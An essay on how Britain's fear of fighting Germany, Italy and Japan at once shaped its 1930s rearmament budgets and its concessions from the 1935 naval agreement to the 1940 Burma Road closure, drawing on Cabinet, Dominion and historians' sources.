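A war against Japan alone would be slow but manageable. Britain would use its fleet to cut off Japan's trade rather than invade, and the Chiefs expected this to take at least two years. A war against Germany and Japan together was much harder. Chatfield counted the 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which kept the German fleet small, as one of the few encouraging facts. But he expected Germany to send its fast, heavily armed ships to attack merchant shipping in the Atlantic, and British battleships would have to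 hunt them. Britain had 15 battleships and battlecruisers, and three were out of service for modernisation or soon would be. Over the next two years, the fleet it could send east would sometimes have one heavy ship more than Japan's and sometimes one fewer, with "no margin for contingencies". Until Britain had dealt with Germany, it could promise only to stay on the defensive in the Far East.

Chatfield thought Japan was very unlikely to attack Britain unless Britain was already at war in Europe. Treisman's model describes this situation, in which fighting one challenger encourages the next. This linked the threats more closely than the shortage of ships did, because the more heavily Britain committed itself against Germany, the more likely it was to have to fight Japan too.

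The Chiefs also worried about reputation. They thought Hong Kong would probably fall, and they saw military advantages in abandoning it at the start of a war with Germany. They decided to hold it anyway, partly because a retreat could give other hostile powers "an exaggerated idea of the weakness of our position".

### Three enemies, December 1937

It was 1937 before the Cabinet told the Chiefs of Staff to include Italy among the possible aggressors. Chatfield described Italy to the Australians and New Zealanders as "resentful and ambitious", and as only moderately strong but located where it could do great damage.

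That winter the Chiefs compared Britain's forces with those of other countries as they would stand in January 1938, and gave their warning about Germany, Italy and Japan. According to Graham's *Failure of the Light* (2019), they advised Chamberlain, by now Prime Minister, that Britain had to gain friends or reduce the number of its enemies. The Cabinet considered the paper on 8 December. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the meeting, *Conclusion CC 46 (37)* (1937), lists it as item ten of eighteen.

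The Chiefs' first remedy, finding an ally, would add ships and divisions, but the ally might also bring its own quarrels. Their second, settling with one enemy, would release forces for use against the others, but that enemy would want something in return. Graham, who defends Chamberlain, argues that the first remedy was not really available. He cites years of bad relations between Britain, France and the United States, and says that British intelligence thought both possible allies were militarily weak. He acknowledges that other historians believe Chamberlain could have had France together with either the Americans or the Soviet Union.

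Two weeks later, on 22 December, the Cabinet noted that the financial limits on defence put "a heavy burden on diplomacy", and that it was therefore desirable to follow up recent talks between Hitler and Lord Halifax, a senior minister.

### Money as a means of defence

The limits came from a review that Chamberlain had started in his last weeks at the Treasury. In February 1937 the government had announced that it might spend as much as £1,500 million on defence over five years, according to Australian officials' *Memorandum prepared for delegation to Imperial Conference*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, then had to fit the three services' plans into that sum. He reported in December 1937 and again on 8 February 1938, in the UK Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938).

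The Treasury had reached £1,500 million by adding tax revenue and borrowing. It thought taxes at their existing level could supply an average of £220 million a year, or £1,100 million over five years, and it was prepared to borrow another £400 million. Anything more would probably have to come from higher taxes.

Inskip accepted the Treasury's reasons for stopping there. He called economic stability "an essential part of our defensive armour", and wrote that nothing did more to deter an aggressor, but that Britain would lose this deterrent at once if other countries saw signs of strain. His argument makes most sense if Britain's best hope lay in a long war, in which it could go on buying food and materials from abroad after its enemies had run short. Spending too much beforehand could weaken Britain's ability to last through such a war. The Chiefs' plan to defeat Japan by blockade also relied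 on outlasting the enemy.

The second limit was a shortage of skilled workers and of factories making armour plate and optical instruments, which higher taxes could not fix. Defence spending had risen from £136 million in 1935 to £187 million in 1936, and the estimate for 1937 was £278 million. Inskip thought industry could absorb a little more than £345 million in 1938. Beyond that, he wrote, the government would have to compel firms and workers as if the country were already at war. Germany was by then spending a far larger share of its national income on arms, so Inskip's limit applied to a peacetime democracy that wanted to go on living normally.

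The services asked for much more money than Inskip had available. The table shows what each service expected to spend over the five years from 1937 to 1941.

| Service | Forecast of October 1937 (£ million) | Forecast of early 1938 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, with the fleet already planned | 534.5 | 625.1 |
| Navy, with the larger fleet the Admiralty wanted | 599.5 | 667.1 |
| Army | 467.4, plus perhaps 100 for items not yet costed | 576.4 |
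| Air force | 467.5 for the existing plan, 650 for a larger one | 567.5 for a compromise |

With air-raid precautions, interest on the loans and a few other items, the total came to between £1,926 million and £1,968 million. The Cabinet had asked the services to cut their plans to £1,500 million, but the services had increased them instead.

Each service was preparing mainly for a different enemy. The bombers and fighters were meant for Germany, and the larger fleet was meant to face Japan while Germany was also hostile. The army's plans now depended on the threat from Italy. In December the Cabinet had decided that the regular army should chiefly defend the empire and man anti-aircraft guns at home, so the War Office stopped planning to land four divisions on the Continent within about 15 days and prepared for a campaign in Egypt. Inskip noted that the War Office would have to reconsider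 its plans if relations with Italy improved permanently. Because total spending was fixed, spending more on one of these dangers meant spending less on the others.

The War Office calculated that changing the expeditionary force's role saved only about £14 million, because an army in the desert needed fewer tanks and shells but far more lorries and stores. Ministers had given up the plan to help France at the start of a war for a saving of less than one per cent of what the services were asking for. They released more resources for air defence by turning two more divisions of the part-time Territorial Army into anti-aircraft units.

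In the air force, Inskip's priorities favoured defence. The Air Ministry kept the whole planned increase in fighters, to 532, with full reserves. It cut the number of bombers it wanted from 1,442 to 1,350, and cut war reserves for everything except fighters from sixteen weeks' supply to about nine. It chose 1,350 because it expected Germany to have that many bombers by the summer of 1938, but Britain would not have that many, with full crews and reserves, until 1941.

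Inskip proposed a ceiling of £1,650 million on defence spending, of which the three services would get £1,570 million. They could spend heavily in 1938 and 1939, and the government would reconsider the whole matter in 1939. He admitted that this only postponed the decision. If the international situation did not improve, Britain would have to choose within two years between defences it could not afford and defences that were not good enough. Just maintaining the forces after 1941 would cost at least £255 million a year, but the Treasury expected to have about £200 million.

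He ended by telling the Cabinet that it was "beyond the resources of this country to make proper provision in peace" against three major powers in three theatres of war. He urged ministers to reduce Britain's commitments and the number of its potential enemies. His conclusion did not mention the Chiefs' other remedy, finding more friends.

### Were the estimates sound?

The people who supplied Inskip's figures had an interest in large ones, as British admirals had when they asked for more battleships around 1900. He noticed that the Admiralty's forecast for the fleet already planned had grown by £90 million in a few months, and that it seemed to cover a significantly larger fleet with the same name. The First Lord of the Admiralty dismissed the planned fleet as "a purely paper conception" and wanted the larger one. The War Office had added £37 million for things like better barracks and recruiting,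 none of which resulted from the new policy.

The Treasury's ceiling was also less fixed than it looked. It rose by £150 million between December and February, after the services had asked for more and the government's revenue had turned out better than expected. The evidence for the shortage of factories and skilled workers is stronger, since Inskip expected the services to be able to spend only about £265 million of the £278 million they had for 1937. The documents cannot show how much more taxation the public would have accepted, because ministers never tested this before 1938.

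#### The German air force

The most important mistakes concerned Germany's air power, and some were worse than the Air Ministry's counts. In November 1934 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the House of Commons that Germany's air force was approaching equality with Britain's and would be almost twice its size by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, who became Prime Minister the following year, replied that Germany probably had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft of all kinds, and perhaps no front-line units yet. German records show that at the end of the year Germany had 565 aircraft of front-line types, many without engines or other essential parts, and that its squadrons held only 146.

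In the spring of 1935, Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force had already caught up with Britain's. The Air Ministry's secret information contradicted him, and German officials at first denied that he could have said anything so inaccurate. But Churchill's confidence and a muddled speech by Baldwin had shaken the government's faith in its own experts. It adopted Scheme C, which was to give Britain 1,512 front-line aircraft at home by the spring of 1937, the number the planners expected Germany to have. According to the official history, the government's attempt to frighten Germany had so far alarmed only the government itself and some of the British public.

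The forecasts for later years were harder to check, and the official history finds no clear evidence of how closely German expansion followed them. The planners' larger error was about how Germany would use its aircraft. In October 1936 the Chiefs' joint planners wrote that Germany's first attacks would be "designed as knock-out blows", according to an extract on the military history website Weapons and Warfare. They meant a massive bombing campaign that would force Britain out of the war in its first weeks. The official history says this idea was based more on speculation than on any evidence of German plans. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, saw a similar problem in the dispute with Churchill. In a letter of March 1937, included in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Government and Civil Service reaction to Churchill's interventions on rearmament* (1937), he wrote that the two sides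 disagreed less about the figures than about "the deductions to be drawn from the figures".

Bomber counts also left out the problem of distance. British planners knew that many of their own bombers could do little against Germany without bases in the Low Countries. The same distance gave London some protection as long as Germany did not hold those countries either.

The estimates were also slow to take account of radar. When Baldwin said in 1932 that "the bomber would always get through", he was right, because nobody could detect bombers early enough for fighters to meet them. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that an aircraft reflected radio waves strongly enough to be detected up to eight miles away. By July his team could detect one at 25 miles or more, and before the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a chain along the coast.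 Building them took longer than planned, so relying on them in 1936 or 1937 would still have been rash.

Ministers do not seem to have fully believed in the knock-out blow, or they would have spent far more on stopping it. Early in 1935 a committee under the head of the air defences asked for 456 anti-aircraft guns and 2,160 searchlights. The government approved 136 guns and 1,008 searchlights, to be ready by the spring of 1940.

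#### The war with three enemies

The planners were too hopeful about Singapore. Their timetable assumed that the French navy would be fighting beside Britain's in European waters, and they thought Japan was unlikely to mount a major expedition against the base. In the summer of 1940 France surrendered and Italy entered the war. That August the Chiefs advised seeking a wide settlement with Japan that included economic concessions. If that failed, Britain should "play for time, cede nothing until we must", according to their advice as printed in *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*. As Chatfield had predicted, Japan attacked when Britain was already fighting Germany and Italy, in December 1941. No main fleet arrived in time, and Singapore fell in 70 days.

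## What did Britain concede to Germany, Italy and Japan?

Ministers had been trying to reduce the number of Britain's enemies for nearly three years when Inskip urged the Cabinet to do so in February 1938. They usually made concessions to one power to free ships, soldiers or money for use against another. The table lists the concessions in chronological order because each one affected Britain's options for the next.

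| Date | Power | What Britain conceded | What it hoped to gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1935 | Germany | A fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of its own | Ships to send against Japan |
| October 1935 to July 1936 | Italy | Ethiopia, after limited sanctions | A battle fleet without losses, for use against Japan |
| March 1936 | Germany | Troops in the Rhineland | Nothing definite |
| From July 1937 | Japan | No armed resistance to the invasion of China | Forces for Europe |
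| March 1938 | Germany | Austria | Nothing definite |
| April 1938 | Italy | Recognition of its rule in Ethiopia | A safe Mediterranean and one enemy fewer |
| September 1938 | Germany | The Sudetenland | Time to build air defences |
| July and August 1939 | Japan | A local settlement at Tientsin in China | A fleet that could stay in Europe |
| July to October 1940 | Japan | Closure of the Burma Road into China | Ships to watch the German and Italian fleets |

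### The naval agreement with Germany, June 1935

The peace treaty of 1919 had left Germany with six old battleships and no submarines. Hitler was going to build a larger fleet regardless of the treaty, and he offered to limit it to 35 per cent of Britain's tonnage. Britain accepted on 18 June 1935. The Admiralty liked the offer because Britain could watch a German fleet of that size with only part of its own fleet and send the rest to Singapore if Japan attacked.

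The naval agreement worked reasonably well. Hitler kept to it until he renounced it in April 1939, and when war began that September his surface fleet was still well below the limit. German shipyards probably could not have built much faster anyway, so the agreement may have done little to restrain Germany. But Britain had also given up little, since nobody was enforcing the old ban.

The greater harm was to Britain's relations with France. Two months earlier, at Stresa in northern Italy, Britain, France and Italy had condemned German rearmament. Britain then approved some of that rearmament without consulting either partner. The French government, already anxious about the German army, now had more reason to doubt that Britain would help it uphold the peace treaty, and so more reason to value Italy's friendship. Within months Britain was asking France to help restrain Italy.

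### Ethiopia, 1935 to 1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Holt, a historian of British policy in the crisis, explains that Mussolini wanted to avenge Italy's defeat at Adowa in 1896, and that a skirmish on the border of Italian Somaliland in December 1934 gave him the opportunity.

British ministers disliked all their options. They wanted Italy as a partner against Germany, and at the end of July Samuel Hoare, the Foreign Secretary, hinted that Mussolini could have nearly everything he wanted if he went slowly and asked for economic concessions. But they also faced an election, and the public believed in the League of Nations. In a September speech to the League in Geneva, Hoare seemed to promise firm resistance to aggression, and the government sent warships to the Mediterranean.

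The Admiralty told Hoare that its ships had no good defence against air attack so close to Italy and that it was not ready for war. The admirals expected to beat the Italian navy but worried about losing battleships, because each took years to replace and every loss would benefit Japan. In a war with Japan, the Mediterranean Fleet would go through the Suez Canal to Singapore, so even a victory over Italy might leave Britain unable to defend its position in the East.

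The League therefore imposed sanctions that hurt Italy without stopping its army. They covered arms, loans and much of Italy's trade, but not oil, and Italian troopships continued to use the Suez Canal. Neither the British nor the French foreign ministry wanted an oil sanction, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. In December Hoare and the French premier, Pierre Laval, worked out a compromise peace that would make one unnecessary. Ethiopia would cede Tigray in the north and the Ogaden in the east, roughly what Italy had already occupied, and Italy would get economic rights over most of the south. Hoare lost his job when the French press published the plan, but nobody then proposed a tougher policy.

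Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May 1936. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1936) shows that MPs were still asking the next day whether Britain would close the Suez Canal to Italian ships, and why it had concentrated naval forces in the eastern Mediterranean for six months. One MP doubted that even an oil sanction would have worked. His doubt was reasonable, because the United States was not a member of the League and its companies could have gone on selling oil. Closing the canal would have worked, but it would probably have meant war.

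Britain lost no battleships, but despite its caution it couldn't use them anywhere else for months. Captain Edward Altham, a retired naval officer, wrote in a 1936 article reproduced by Papers Past that restraining "a second-class naval Power" had stripped the home and overseas squadrons. He thought Britain would have found it very hard to protect its merchant ships if trouble had broken out elsewhere. The League dropped the sanctions in July. By then Mussolini resented Britain for opposing him and had seen that it would not fight. He came to an understanding with Hitler that autumn.

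Either of two clearer policies might have left Britain better off. It could have offered Mussolini terms before he invaded Ethiopia and kept him as a partner against Germany, or it could have used its navy to stop him. The first would have meant openly sacrificing a member of the League, and the second would have risked ships it needed against Japan. Ministers chose neither, which made Italy a third potential enemy, with a navy on the British fleet's shortest route to Singapore.

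### The Rhineland, March 1936

Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, while the British fleet was still concentrated against Italy. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy had both guaranteed that the region would stay demilitarised. By then Britain was helping to impose sanctions on Italy, so there was no prospect of the two acting together.

Anthony Eden, Hoare's successor, told the French that Britain would not support military action. According to Spartacus Educational's *Appeasement*, the Chiefs of Staff thought Britain was in no position to go to war over the issue. They also advised that if there was any danger of war with Germany, Britain should first get out of its commitments in the Mediterranean, which were taking up almost all its resources. Hitler later said that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched into the Rhineland.

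The quarrel with Italy probably strengthened a decision ministers would have made anyway. They did not regard Germany's move into the Rhineland as unprovoked aggression, and many people in Britain thought Germany was entitled to put soldiers on its own territory. The concession freed no British forces, since Britain had none facing the Rhineland. It weakened France's position, because Germany could now fortify its western border and hold off a French attack with fewer men while it dealt with its eastern neighbours.

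### The attempt to win back Italy, 1937 to 1938

On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his senior commanders how he might use a war between Italy and the western powers. According to the record that prosecutors read out at the Nuremberg trial, reproduced by PHDN (1945), he expected that Britain would not go to war with Germany while it was fighting Italy, and that France would not act without British support. He would then attack Austria and Czechoslovakia with "the speed of lightning". British ministers did not know about this meeting, but it shows they had good reason to fear a war with one of the three powers because of what another might do.

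Chamberlain, Prime Minister since May 1937, wanted a general settlement with Mussolini. Eden, his Foreign Secretary, wanted Italy to do something first to show that it was sincere. According to a chronology at ibiblio, Eden hoped in February 1938 that Italy would back Austria against Germany. He resigned on 20 February, and Lord Halifax replaced him.

Eden's test would have been useful. In 1934, when Austrian Nazis killed their country's chancellor, Mussolini had sent troops to the border to warn Germany off. When German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938, he did nothing. Britain protested, and Chamberlain told the House of Commons that only force could have stopped Germany. Halifax had in any case told Hitler the previous November that Britain did not object to changes in Austria, Czechoslovakia and Danzig, a German-speaking city under League protection, as long as they came about peacefully.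 By the time Britain and Italy signed their agreement in Rome on 16 April, Mussolini had already stopped opposing a German takeover of Austria, which was what Britain most needed from him.

Under the agreement, Britain would recognise Italian rule in Ethiopia, and Italy promised to withdraw its troops from the civil war in Spain and leave the balance in the Mediterranean as it was. *Giving In is not always Giving Up* (Bronchtein, 2017) classes this as a limited political trade. It was less one-sided than Britain's other concessions, since both governments made promises. However, Britain was accepting a conquest that Italy had already completed in return for promises about Italy's future conduct. The agreement took effect in November 1938, and Italy seized Albania in April 1939.

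Britain gained little from its concessions to Italy. Mussolini mediated at Munich, but government historians in *What's the context?* (2013) think he enjoyed the chance to show off and was bound to support Hitler in the end. He and his foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, could not understand why Britain would feel obliged to fight if France went to war for Czechoslovakia.

Italy did stay neutral when Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939, and this helped in the way Chamberlain had hoped. Richard Casey, an Australian minister then visiting London, asked whether Britain could send battleships to Singapore if necessary. Eden, who was back in the government, told Chamberlain that Italy's neutrality should make the question easier to answer than it had been a few months before (*Mr A. Eden, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs*). But the 1938 agreement probably had little to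 do with Italy's neutrality. Mussolini had told Hitler that Italy lacked the materials for a long war, and he joined in as soon as France was collapsing.

Britain had better results with Italy the one time it was firm. In September 1937 Britain and France agreed at Nyon, in Switzerland, to patrol against unidentified submarines that were sinking merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The submarines were in fact Italian. The sinkings largely stopped, and in February 1938 Italy agreed to even tougher patrols. The demand was limited, and Britain and France had plenty of destroyers nearby to enforce it.

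### Czechoslovakia, March to September 1938

After Germany took Austria, its territory surrounded the western half of Czechoslovakia on three sides. France had promised to defend the Czechs, and Britain had to decide whether to back France. A document published by History Commons sets out two possibilities that Chamberlain asked the Chiefs of Staff to examine. Britain could join France, Czechoslovakia and some south-eastern European countries in promising to resist Germany by force, or it could assure France of immediate support if France had to fight for Czechoslovakia.

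#### The advice of March 1938

The Chiefs of Staff replied that no military action by Britain and its possible allies could stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia, the western part of Czechoslovakia, and that restoring the country afterwards would require a long war and Germany's complete defeat. They thought it more than probable that Italy and Japan would use such a war to pursue their own aims, so ministers should expect a world war rather than a limited European one.

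The Cabinet considered this advice on 22 March. Two days earlier, Chamberlain had written to his sister that a look at the map was enough to show that Britain and France could not save Czechoslovakia, and that he had "abandoned any idea of giving guarantees" (quoted by the military historian Murray). He may already have known what the Chiefs would say, but the reason he gave his sister was geography, which would have applied just as much if Italy and Japan had been friendly.

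Chatfield later gave a different picture of how ministers saw the danger that month. On 11 July 1939, then Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, he told the Australian High Commissioner, Stanley Bruce, that in March 1938 the government had not regarded a war with all three powers as highly probable, because it hoped to detach Italy from Germany (*Record of Meeting held at Dominions Office*, 1939). The two statements can both be true, because the Chiefs were describing what would follow if war broke out over Czechoslovakia, and ministers may have thought such a war unlikely. But Chatfield had a motive for presenting the triple danger as new. He had chaired the Chiefs when they gave their advice, and in 1939 he was explaining to an annoyed ally why Britain had gone back on a promise to send ships.

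#### The advice of September 1938

In mid-September 1938, with Hitler threatening to invade, the Chiefs repeated that Britain and France could not prevent a Czech defeat. They also warned that the strain on the empire would be dangerous if Italy or Japan joined the war. Britain's forces, existing or planned, were not designed to fight all three powers at once, even with France and Russia as allies.

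On 20 September, General Ismay, the Secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, advised the Cabinet in a note that if war with Germany had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months' time (National Archives, *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*). He accepted that absorbing Czechoslovakia would add to Germany's prestige and war potential, and would probably let it put stronger land forces into the field against France and Britain. But he thought Britain could catch up in air defence, or at least greatly reduce Germany's lead, which would substantially reduce Germany's only chance of a quick victory. He reached these conclusions without mentioning Italy or Japan.

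Chamberlain was also thinking about air attack. On 24 September, back from his second meeting with Hitler, he told the Cabinet that he had flown up the river over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had asked himself what protection Britain could give the thousands of homes below, and felt that the country could not justify going to war that day. Grimwood quotes this account in *Aftermath of Munich*, a thesis on British rearmament in the following year. He argues that the Chiefs underrated the Czech army, and that Chamberlain wanted to prevent war altogether, not just postpone it. Chamberlain had come away from his first meeting believing that Hitler would keep his word.

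Italy would probably have joined a war over Czechoslovakia sooner or later, but Japan is more doubtful. Most of its army was in China, and when its generals again proposed an alliance with Germany in July 1938, they wanted one directed mainly, if not wholly, against the Soviet Union. The German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, wanted something broader, according to ibiblio's *The Failure of Hirota's Policy*. Japan might therefore have entered the war if the Soviet Union, which had a treaty with Czechoslovakia, did. Soviet help could have made Britain stronger in Europe but the Far East more dangerous.

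#### What Munich gained

Britain hoped to gain time at Munich, and it used that time well in the air. Grimwood finds that by September 1939 British factories were producing as many aircraft as Germany's, fighter and bomber squadrons had better machines, and radar covered most of the country. Germany used the same months too, and it also gained from what Britain and France had handed over.

Munich also increased the demands on Britain. France had lost an ally with about 35 divisions and looked to Britain to replace them. Chamberlain strongly opposed sending a large army to the Continent, a task his ministers had given up in December 1937. He gave way in early 1939, and that spring Britain introduced peacetime conscription. After Germany seized Prague and Italy seized Albania, Britain also guaranteed Poland, Romania and Greece. These promises limited what it could do against Japan.

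### China and Tientsin, 1937 to 1939

When Japan began its full-scale war in China in July 1937, Britain had more money invested there than any other Western country. In October Chamberlain told the Cabinet that it would be suicidal to pick a quarrel with Japan while Europe was so dangerous. Britain protested at Japanese attacks on its ships and citizens, gave China modest help and avoided using force.

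Ministers did not try very hard to appease Japan, either. In *Mr R.G. Casey, Treasurer, to Mr J.A. Lyons, Prime Minister*, the Australian Treasurer responded to a professor who wanted an understanding with Japan. Casey wrote that Britain had sought one for years, but "the Japanese have asked too high a price".

In June 1939 Britain and Japan quarrelled at Tientsin, a port in northern China where Britain ran its own settlement. British officials refused to hand over four Chinese men whom the Japanese accused of murder, and on 14 June the Japanese army blockaded the settlement.

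DFAT's *Record of Meeting held in U.K. Prime Minister's Room* (1939) shows how Chamberlain explained his reasoning two weeks later to Bruce and the New Zealand High Commissioner, William Jordan. British planners had always imagined that a war would begin in Europe and that Japan might join it later, but now it might start in the East. If Britain sent its fleet to Singapore, Germany and Italy would find the temptation to attack "almost irresistible", and Britain had just promised to defend several countries in Europe. It also had few battleships, and a fleet too weak to fight the Japanese would be useless at Singapore. He concluded that Britain should avoid war with Japan if it could.

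Chamberlain did not expect the Japanese to go to extremes. He said they had their "plate full" in China and had to reckon with the United States. Bruce thought the Foreign Office had been too rigid over technicalities at Tientsin, and that Australia would support any reasonable settlement short of "intolerable humiliation". He was much more worried about the fleet. The Admiralty had told him in November 1938 that it would send seven battleships to Singapore, and that concerns about the Mediterranean would not prevent this. In March 1939 Chamberlain telegraphed that Britain faced a combination of enemies "never envisaged in our earlier plans". But the Chiefs of Staff had warned of this combination in December 1937, and Bruce reminded ministers in July 1939 that he had discussed exactly this with the Admiralty.

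By July the navy had decided it must keep at least six battleships and battlecruisers in home waters. It could no longer simply abandon the eastern Mediterranean, as it had once planned. Chatfield explained that if Britain left, the French might withdraw two fast ships from the Atlantic to protect themselves against Italy, and Britain's new allies would be very upset. He suggested gathering the ships meant for the East at Alexandria in Egypt, so that everyone would be unsure of Britain's plans. Nobody had decided what Britain would do if war began with Japan.

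Britain therefore had good reason to settle. In July Sir Robert Craigie, the ambassador in Tokyo, agreed a statement recognising that Japanese forces in China had special security needs and that Britain would not obstruct them. In August Britain agreed to hand over the four men, but it refused Japan's wider demands about Chinese silver and currency. The fleet stayed in Europe, and Japan stayed neutral when war began in September.

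The settlement was only part of the reason for that. On 23 August Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union, Japan's main enemy, without warning the Japanese, and the government in Tokyo fell. But the concession achieved what Chamberlain wanted and did little harm to Britain, though it harmed the Chinese, above all the four prisoners.

### The Burma Road, 1940

When France surrendered in June 1940, Britain lost the navy it had relied on to contain the Italians. Inskip, now Lord Caldecote and responsible for relations with the Dominions, passed the Chiefs' conclusions to Australia on 28 June (Caldecote, 1940, *Lord Caldecote, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs, to Commonwealth Government*). He explained that Britain had to watch the German and Italian fleets by itself and could not also send a fleet east. The Chiefs asked Australia for a division of troops for Malaya instead.

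Japan was then demanding that Britain close the Burma Road, the main supply route from British territory to the Chinese government. Craigie reported in early July that the Japanese would treat the reply Britain was considering as a refusal, and that friendly Japanese sources had told him a refusal would lead at once to war. Caldecote passed this report on to the Australians. In *Memorandum read to War Cabinet by Mr J. McEwen*, John McEwen, Australia's Minister for External Affairs, listed the main facts for Australia's War Cabinet: no British fleet could go to Singapore, the Americans showed every sign of staying out, and the Chiefs of Staff stressed the "impossibility of facing war with Japan".

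Craigie suggested suspending traffic in war material for three months, as NZETC's *The Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs to the Governor-General* (1940) records. The ban began in mid-July and covered arms, ammunition, petrol, lorries and railway material. The two governments were supposed to use the three months to seek a general peace in the Far East.

New Zealand objected strongly. In a message available at NZETC, its government told the Australians that conceding to threats was not a promising way to avoid war, that the concession came at China's expense and broke international undertakings, and that it risked American resentment. In mid-July the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, had already publicly called the closure an unwarranted obstacle to world trade, as Menzies noted in *Mr R. G. Menzies, Prime Minister, to Mr S. M. Bruce*. Britain was offending the United States,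 whose help it needed most, to placate Japan, which it could not fight.

Bruce supported using the three months to seek a wide settlement, but he warned that merely ending the war in China would make Britain's position much worse, because it would free Japan for adventures elsewhere (Bruce 1940, *Mr S. M. Bruce, High Commissioner in London*). Japan was overstretched too, which benefited Britain, and Chamberlain had counted on this over Tientsin. Any concession that helped Japan win in China also helped free its army to fight elsewhere.

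The diplomacy produced nothing. By September Caldecote saw no sign that Japan meant to keep its side of the bargain, and Britain had not put its proposal for a general settlement to the Japanese government, as Australia's Department of External Affairs noted. The Japanese cabinet that negotiated the deal had fallen on 16 July, the day before the closure. The army brought it down because of its cautious line towards Britain and the United States, according to ibiblio's *Fourth Year of the China Incident (1940)*, a Japanese account of the year. The next cabinet decided on 27 July to expand southwards, towards the British, French and Dutch colonies, and on 27 September Japan signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. The army had drafted the southern plan on 4 July, so Britain's concession did not cause it, but the concession did not restrain the army either.

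Even so, closing the Burma Road did Britain very little direct harm. In August the Chiefs of Staff put the China trade at two per cent of Britain's total, and thought that losing it would not affect the war. Heavy rain also reduced traffic on the road in those months. Britain avoided risking war with Japan while German aircraft were attacking its cities and an invasion seemed possible. By 18 October, when Britain reopened the road, Germany had not invaded and the United States had stopped selling scrap iron to Japan. Japanese aircraft began bombing the road the same day, but Japan did not go to war with Britain for another fourteen months. Refusing to close the road in July might have been safe too, since the Japanese navy opposed using force in the south, but ministers could not have known that.

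### How the pattern differed from 1900

Ripsman and Levy, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, distinguish two kinds of concession. One reduces a secondary threat so that a state can concentrate on a greater one, and the other buys time against the main threat. Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900 were mostly of the first kind. Ministers gave way in the Americas and kept their forces for use against France and Russia, and in 1898 they made France back down at Fashoda.

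In the 1930s Britain made both kinds of concession at the same time. Officials had called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" early in 1934, so following the example of 1900 would have meant settling with Italy or Japan and resisting Germany. Instead, Germany received the first concession, in June 1935, and the most valuable one, at Munich. Ministers conceded to Italy partly to keep the fleet available against Japan, and they avoided a quarrel with Japan because of the threats from Germany and Italy. One argument for conceding to Germany was that Italy and Japan might join a war on its side.

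Each argument was reasonable by itself, but together they gave ministers a reason to yield to all three powers. Until the spring of 1939, Britain used the strength it had saved only for rearmament, and not to resist any of them. Rearmament was useful, but Germany was rearming too.

From March 1939 Britain went back to something like the policy of 1900. It promised to fight Germany, settled with Japan at Tientsin and tried to keep Italy neutral. Closing the Burma Road fits this policy as well. But Britain now had to carry it out while facing a hostile Italy, without the Czech army and, from June 1940, without France.

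## Did the three threats cause the appeasement of Germany?

Britain conceded most to Germany, the enemy its planners feared most. *Guilty Men*, a polemic that three journalists published in 1940 under the name Cato, blamed appeasement on the ministers themselves. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* dates the orthodox interpretation of appeasement from that book. Its argument assumed that Britain had been strong enough to act differently. Once historians could read the government's papers, many doubted this, and they have disagreed ever since about what motivated Chamberlain and his colleagues.

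### Too many enemies

Kennedy is the historian most closely associated with overstretch, but he traced the British habit of appeasement to four sources: a moral preference for settling disputes by reason, dependence on foreign trade, an empire exposed all over the world, and voters who wanted money spent at home.

Treisman gives it more weight. In the policy debates of the 1930s, he finds a strong fear that sending forces to fight Germany would invite attacks elsewhere, and he notes that British strategy had traditionally put India, Burma, the Middle East and the African colonies ahead of fighting in Europe. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The British Policy of Appeasement toward Hitler and Nazi Germany* adds the fear that if Britain lost a war, it might have to give up its colonies in the peace settlement, as Germany had in 1919.

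Treisman's most striking evidence comes from 1934, when Chamberlain, arguing for more aircraft, went as far as suggesting that Britain stop defending the naval base at Singapore. That year he also urged the Air Ministry to plan for Germany becoming a major threat within five years. Treisman infers that Chamberlain saw the Nazi danger early and that his disputes with the planners were about whether to buy warships against Japan or aircraft against Germany. He also thinks Chamberlain became more eager to appease as evidence of Hitler's ambitions mounted.

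This is a good answer to the view that Chamberlain was simply naive, but it does not fit Treisman's own model very well. Chamberlain's 1934 plan would have weakened Britain against Japan to deter Germany, which is the reverse of conceding to Germany to protect the East. Treisman says that Chamberlain lost the debate, but he lost it over Singapore, not over aircraft. In the following years, spending on the air force, which Britain was building for use against Germany, grew faster than spending on the navy. If ministers had conceded to Germany mainly to hold off Japan, they would have had more reason to put ships first.

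The political scientist Christopher Layne also starts from Britain's limited money and lack of allies, but he thinks Chamberlain was trying to deter Germany cheaply. Bombers would threaten German cities and fighters would prevent a quick British defeat, so Hitler would face a long war in which the empire's resources gave Britain the advantage. Chamberlain described a similar aim in 1939, saying he wanted forces that would stop the other side from winning "except at such a cost as to make it not worth while" (quoted in *When states appease*, Trubowitz and Harris, 2014).

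### Buying time

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy agree that British leaders understood the Nazi threat. They argue that Britain made concessions mainly to gain time to rearm, rather than to secure lasting peace by satisfying Germany's grievances, as appeasement is popularly understood. British leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis of March 1936, and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. They did not expect concessions to prevent war in the end.

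This would explain why Germany received the most concessions, since a government that needs time to arm makes them to the enemy it is arming against. But the explanation holds only if ministers expected a war. General Ismay's note of September 1938, which advised delay, is good evidence that they did.

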